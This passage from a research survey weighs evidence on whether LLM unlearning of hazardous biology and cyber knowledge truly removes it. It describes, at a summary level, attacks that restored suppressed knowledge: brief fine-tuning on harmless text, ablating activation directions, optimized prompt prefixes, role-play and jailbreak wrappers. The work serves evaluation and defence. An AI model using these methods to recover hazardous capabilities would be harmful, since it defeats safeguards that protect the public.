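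Some unlearned models depend less on wording. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) reports that a model unlearned with its method scored 27.2% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions in English and no higher in Chinese, Spanish or Russian. Three jailbreak-style wrappers, one of them a role-play, raised the score to at most 29.5%. The role-play is close to the missing persona test, and the result is mostly reassuring, but it concerns one method tested by its own developers. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), which studies models that generate text by filling in masked words, finds that forgetting of invented authors also persisted when the questions were paraphrased.

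### How much of this is scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that most reported prompt sensitivity is an artifact of scoring. They tested seven intact models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. When they scored by the probabilities of the answer options, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge model graded the written answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point. The model had given right answers in forms that the scoring rule didn't recognize.

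However, averages can hide changes on individual questions. Human raters checked 50 questions from each benchmark and found the same verdict under all 12 templates for 73% of them. On the hardest science benchmark, the figure was only 52%.

The argument explains most of the tenfold rise that Doshi and Stickland reported in unlearned models, since their scoring rule counted a failure to answer as a lack of knowledge. It probably also explains Gupta and colleagues' translation results, though in the other direction, because the scoring rule there may have missed leaks.

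The scoring method can't explain the results for ELM. With irrelevant Hindi text, ELM's score rose to 57% whether Jang and colleagues scored its written answers or its letter probabilities, and the model wrote a valid letter nearly every time. The scoring method also can't explain why a virus name among the options lowered RMU's score but not its base model's, or why a few harmless biology questions raised ELM's score by 29 points and lowered its base model's by 2. In each case, the same scoring rule gave very different results for the unlearned model and its base model.

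A judge model wouldn't solve the problem either. It can recognize a right answer in unusual wording, but gibberish contains no answer to recognize, and the judge that Gupta and colleagues used accepted fluent but made-up answers. Hua and colleagues also didn't test unlearned models, whose failures to answer often result from the unlearning itself. For these models, it is safest to publish the response rate, the accuracy of the written answers and the accuracy by letter side by side. A rise in all three, as with ELM, is hard to dismiss as an artifact.

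## Evidence from the model's weights and internal states

Prompting alone can't show that knowledge has been removed from a model's weights, so researchers also read unlearned models' activations, or change the weights slightly and test again. These methods can find knowledge that no known prompt brings out. Their results still depend partly on the prompt's wording, because the wording affects the activations, and researchers usually test the changed model with the standard prompt template.

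### Reading answers from activations

The tester trains a linear probe to predict the right answers from the model's activations at one layer, tries it on new questions, and repeats the procedure at the other layers. The probe doesn't use the model's written output, so it can detect knowledge even in a model that produces gibberish.

A successful probe sets a lower limit on the information in the activations, but *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) adds that the probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. Chance can be the wrong baseline. When *Erased, but Not Gone* tested image classifiers with ten classes, a probe still recognized the forgotten class 46.0% of the time after one unlearning method. This was well above chance but close to the figure for a model retrained without the class, which had apparently learned enough from other images for a probe to recognize the missing one.

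Failed probes are also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues' probes did only slightly better than chance on RMU models. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, got a similar result with the logit lens, which applies a model's own output layer to the activations at earlier layers. On WMDP's biology questions, accuracy at the best layer was 66.2% for the base Zephyr-7B and 31.8% for the RMU version. But they recovered most of the knowledge when they tested the same RMU weights in other ways.

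Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, show mathematically how activations can contain information that never reaches the output. The output layer turns the final activations R into a score for every possible next word piece:

V = W · R + b

Suppose that for some direction v, W · v has the same value for every word piece. Moving the activations along v then changes all the scores by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Information stored along v therefore has no effect on what the model writes, but a different decoder could recover it.

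They trained such decoders on WMDP's biology questions with the options removed, using 80% of the questions for training and the rest for testing. The model treated with RMU had a lower multiple-choice score than those treated with NPO or SimNPO, but the new decoders recovered substantial hazardous content from its activations. It is uncertain how much of this content the model had kept, because a decoder trained on hundreds of hazardous answers may learn to produce plausible ones by itself. The WMDP experiment could not measure that effect because it did not include a model that had never been taught the material.

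Measures of the knowledge left in a model's activations can still be useful as warnings. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) found that attacks succeeded more often on models in which it measured more residual knowledge.

### Brief training on harmless text

The other design changes the weights. A tester scores the unlearned model, trains it briefly on text that doesn't contain the answers, and scores it again. If the score returns to near the base model's, the model can't have learned the missing facts from the new text.

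Łucki and colleagues did this with the released RMU version of Zephyr-7B and with two versions they trained themselves, one with NPO and one with ordinary refusal training on the same hazardous topics. The table shows the models' scores on WMDP's biology questions, including their scores under other attacks. The base model scored 64.4%.

| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
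| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Optimized text before the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Training on 10 harmless examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| One direction per layer removed from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |

After training on ten examples, the RMU model had about 93% of the base model's above-chance score. Ten examples can't teach the answers to hundreds of questions. The examples came from the material that unlearning was supposed to preserve, which includes general biology, although Łucki and colleagues call them unrelated. RMU also looked best of the three methods by the logit lens and worst after further training, so developers who relied on different tests could rank the methods in opposite orders.

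In 2026 a researcher trained six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which are far from virology. The WMDP biology score rose in all six. In five of them, MMLU fell or rose only slightly, so general improvement doesn't explain their gains in biology. The RMU version's biology score rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the base model's 73.2%, while its MMLU score fell by 3 points. The smallest gain in biology was 5 points, in a model trained to say that it didn't know.

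The researcher also checked whether the models could explain their new right answers, mainly after a different intervention that removed a direction from the activations of two RMU-type models. Only 40% of the new right answers in one model and 47% in the other came with reasoning that supported them. The rest had contradictory reasoning or text that didn't support the chosen letter. The pattern was similar in a smaller check after the mathematics training, though the rater in that check knew which model had produced each answer.

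Those percentages probably understate how much of the restored knowledge was genuine. Only 60% to 63% of explanations passed even on questions that the same models had answered correctly all along. Much of the bad reasoning therefore came from damage to the models, and a fair estimate of false gains has to allow for that.

### Relearning and learning

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, distinguish relearning, in which training revives knowledge the model had kept, from learning the facts again. In their clearest experiment, they taught a model lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred, then made it unlearn the pair. They then trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". The model went on to write "Mark" in every test if the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, but in none if it had appeared only once. The retraining text was the same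 kind in both cases, so the difference must come from what the model had learned before unlearning.

The subject of the text also mattered. Lists ending in "Anthony" brought the pair back in 100% of tests, lists of women's names in 20%, and gibberish in 9%. A tester who tried only gibberish might have concluded that little of the knowledge remained.

Their WMDP result is harder to interpret. They trained unlearned models on general paragraphs about the subjects of 15 questions, after checking that the paragraphs contained no direct answers. A judge model then rated free-text answers to 70 questions from 1 to 10. For Zephyr, the average fell from 5.92 to 1.27 after gradient ascent and rose to 6.2 after retraining. The final score is higher than the base model's, so the paragraphs may have taught the model something new, or the judge may have scored the new style of answer more highly. For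 models unlearned with RMU, retraining restored the ability to answer multiple-choice questions but not the ability to complete sentences.

Feng, Xu and colleagues object more generally in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests put substantial new information into the model. Training can also repair a model that unlearning has broken. In the mathematics experiment, one model's biology score rose from 26.4% to 54.1%, but its MMLU score also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%, so the researcher treated this model as confounded. Still, mathematics problems can't have taught it virology, so it had probably retained at least some of its biology knowledge after unlearning.

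The form of the sentences used in retraining can affect whether unlearned information returns. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget the names of invented authors from TOFU. At one stage of unlearning by gradient ascent, retraining on other facts about those authors didn't bring the names back. Retraining on questions about different authors' names did, because the questions had the same form. Unlearning had suppressed the stock phrasing of the answers more than the names, so training on that phrasing restored the names. When Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the questions before unlearning, the names largely stayed forgotten.

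A retraining test can therefore have the same weakness as a benchmark with one fixed template. The score may fail to return because the tester trained the model on sentences of the wrong form.

### Comparing with a never-taught model

A model that was never taught the capability can serve as a control here, as it does for personas. The tester gives this model and the unlearned model the same brief training, then subtracts the never-taught model's rise in score from the unlearned model's. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) applies this subtraction to image classifiers. It treats a high score after retraining as strong evidence only when the score exceeds that of a matched model retrained without the forgotten class.

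For hazardous biology, such models now exist. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the full data and some on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. The stronger filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. For comparison, they also applied circuit breaking to the model trained on the full data. Like RMU, circuit breaking disrupts activations on hazardous text.

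They then trained both kinds of model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Since the articles didn't give the filtered models this knowledge, they can't have supplied it to the circuit-broken ones. This makes it more likely that the rises Łucki and colleagues reported, and those Doshi and Stickland got with unrelated web pages, came from retained knowledge, although those experiments used different base models.

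The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (word pieces) of hazardous biology papers. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier studies found that undoing filtering took orders of magnitude more computation than undoing safeguards added after training.

#### Better baselines than random guessing

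O'Brien and colleagues also found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. If a persona raises an unlearned model's score from 27% to 45%, the rise is too large to be chance, but it could come from a new preference for long answers. Scores of 60% or more, like those after the brief retraining, are much harder to explain this way.

O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the other options. When they attacked the filtered models by altering their activations, multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far, but scores on the second version did not. They suspect that the attack raised scores through a general trick for answering multiple-choice questions. Without the second version, a tester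 could have taken the rise as evidence that the models had hidden knowledge, though they had never been taught it.

Comparing unlearned models with models that were never taught the same facts can also show that a test uses too few wordings. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught small models invented facts, applied several unlearning methods, and trained matching models without those facts. Some unlearned models came close to the never-taught ones on the wordings used in training. But on new paraphrases, their loss on the forgotten facts was 2.82 nats (units of log probability) lower than the never-taught level, so on this measure the right answer was about 17 times as probable as in the never-taught models. Two never-taught models trained separately usually differed by less than 1 nat.

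#### Why speed is a poor measure

The speed of relearning may not be a reliable measure of how much a model has kept. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) infers that an unlearned image classifier has implicitly retained the forgotten data because it relearns much faster than a retrained one. Two recent results on language models weaken this inference.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, changed the speed without changing what the models could do. Inside a language model, many calculations multiply a "query" q by a "key" k. Multiplying all the queries by a constant α and dividing all the keys by it has no effect on the result:

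(αq) · (k/α) = q · k

Rescaling a model leaves its answers exactly the same but changes how training moves its weights. When Rosati and colleagues trained O'Brien's models on WMDP biology, the unfiltered model typically reached 60% accuracy on the training questions after 125 updates, and the filtered model after 150. After rescaling, the unfiltered model took 225 updates, so it relearned more slowly than the filtered model even though its knowledge was unchanged.

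They suggest that filtering may offer little or no protection once this is taken into account. Their evidence is too limited to support that, because their runs lasted 293 updates with three random seeds, while O'Brien and colleagues' attacks lasted up to 10,000 steps and used scientific papers. But the shorter runs do show that models can differ in speed without differing in knowledge.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found that a model can also learn a subject more slowly than one that was never taught it. They filtered medical text out of the training data and, throughout training, periodically pushed the model away from some of the text they had removed. At about 1 billion parameters, this model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model's performance on such papers, while a model trained with filtering alone needed only 0.10 million. The twentyfold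 difference suggests that the extra training made medicine harder to learn, but it doesn't mean that the model knew twenty times less.

Slow relearning may therefore be a useful safeguard even where it is poor evidence of removal. The strongest evidence that a model retained knowledge is that it recovers facts the retraining text didn't contain, while a model that was never taught those facts doesn't improve when trained on the same text. Rescaling may change how quickly the facts return, but it can't add them to the weights.

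### Does unlearning install a detector?

One possible explanation for many of these results is that unlearning leaves most of the knowledge in place and adds a detector that responds to hazardous-looking text and disrupts whatever comes next. Changing the framing would then restore the score if it kept the detector from responding, and brief training would restore it by weakening the detector.

RMU's training is likely to produce such a mechanism, since it scrambles activations on hazardous text and preserves them on harmless text. Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, describe the result as "junk" that floods the activations in hazardous contexts. When they removed the junk's direction, the model became mostly coherent again and regained much of its hazardous knowledge, though not all. They concluded that RMU also has a deeper effect.

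Unlearning may have removed less knowledge than it first seemed. Łucki and colleagues compared an unlearned model with its base model to find directions they could remove. The unlearned model scored 54.2% when they removed a single direction at all layers, and 64.7%, slightly above the base model, when they removed a different direction at each layer. A few dozen directions, the same for every question, could hardly contain the answers, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

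Harmless questions provide similar evidence. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) compares words from the forgotten material to the trigger of a backdoor, a hidden behavior that starts when a certain input appears. An unlearned model can fail a harmless question just because the question contains such a word. Thaker and colleagues saw this when they added a virus name as a wrong answer option.

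Jang et al. and Doshi and Stickland found that ordinary rewordings recovered almost nothing from the same released model, which is the main evidence against RMU having an easily avoided detector. However, Łucki et al. searched for a string that would keep the model from recognizing the hazardous subject, and found one that raised its score to 53.9% when placed before the question. So at least one kind of framing gets past the detector, but they needed access to the weights to find it.

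Even so, a persona might not bypass RMU's detector, which seems to respond to the subject of the question, and a persona doesn't change that. A claimed identity might persuade a model to stop refusing, but the detector seems to be separate from refusal. In the 2026 experiment on six models, the researcher could cleanly switch off refusal in only one, a variant of RMU. Its refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 0%, but its WMDP score didn't rise, and the confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points.

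No published study appears to have tested the detector hypothesis with personas. Someone with the weights could easily measure the detector directly by asking an RMU model the same questions with and without a persona and comparing how far the activations move along the junk direction. If the persona reduced that movement and raised the score, and a neutral passage of the same length did neither, the result would support the hypothesis. If the movement stayed the same, a rise in the score would need another explanation.

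### Who can reach what remains

If training on harmless data restores hazardous knowledge, some of that knowledge was still in the weights, though it may still be true that no framing brings it out. Knowledge that can be restored only by changing the model's weights or removing directions from its activations may be out of reach for someone who can only send prompts to a hosted model.

The distinction is less clear when a company lets customers train a hosted model on their own data. Hu, Fu and colleagues point out that customers could retrain an unlearned model this way without having its weights. The company could reject training data about hazardous subjects, but Yoon and colleagues warn that harmless sentences of the right form would be harder to spot. The distinction is also less clear for optimized text. Finding it takes access to the weights, but anyone who has the text can paste it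 into a prompt if the released and hosted models are the same.

A model can still help when its weights lack the relevant knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology and put the relevant scientific abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well because they could read answers they had never learned. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models prevented this, but no model withstood the abstracts combined with further training.
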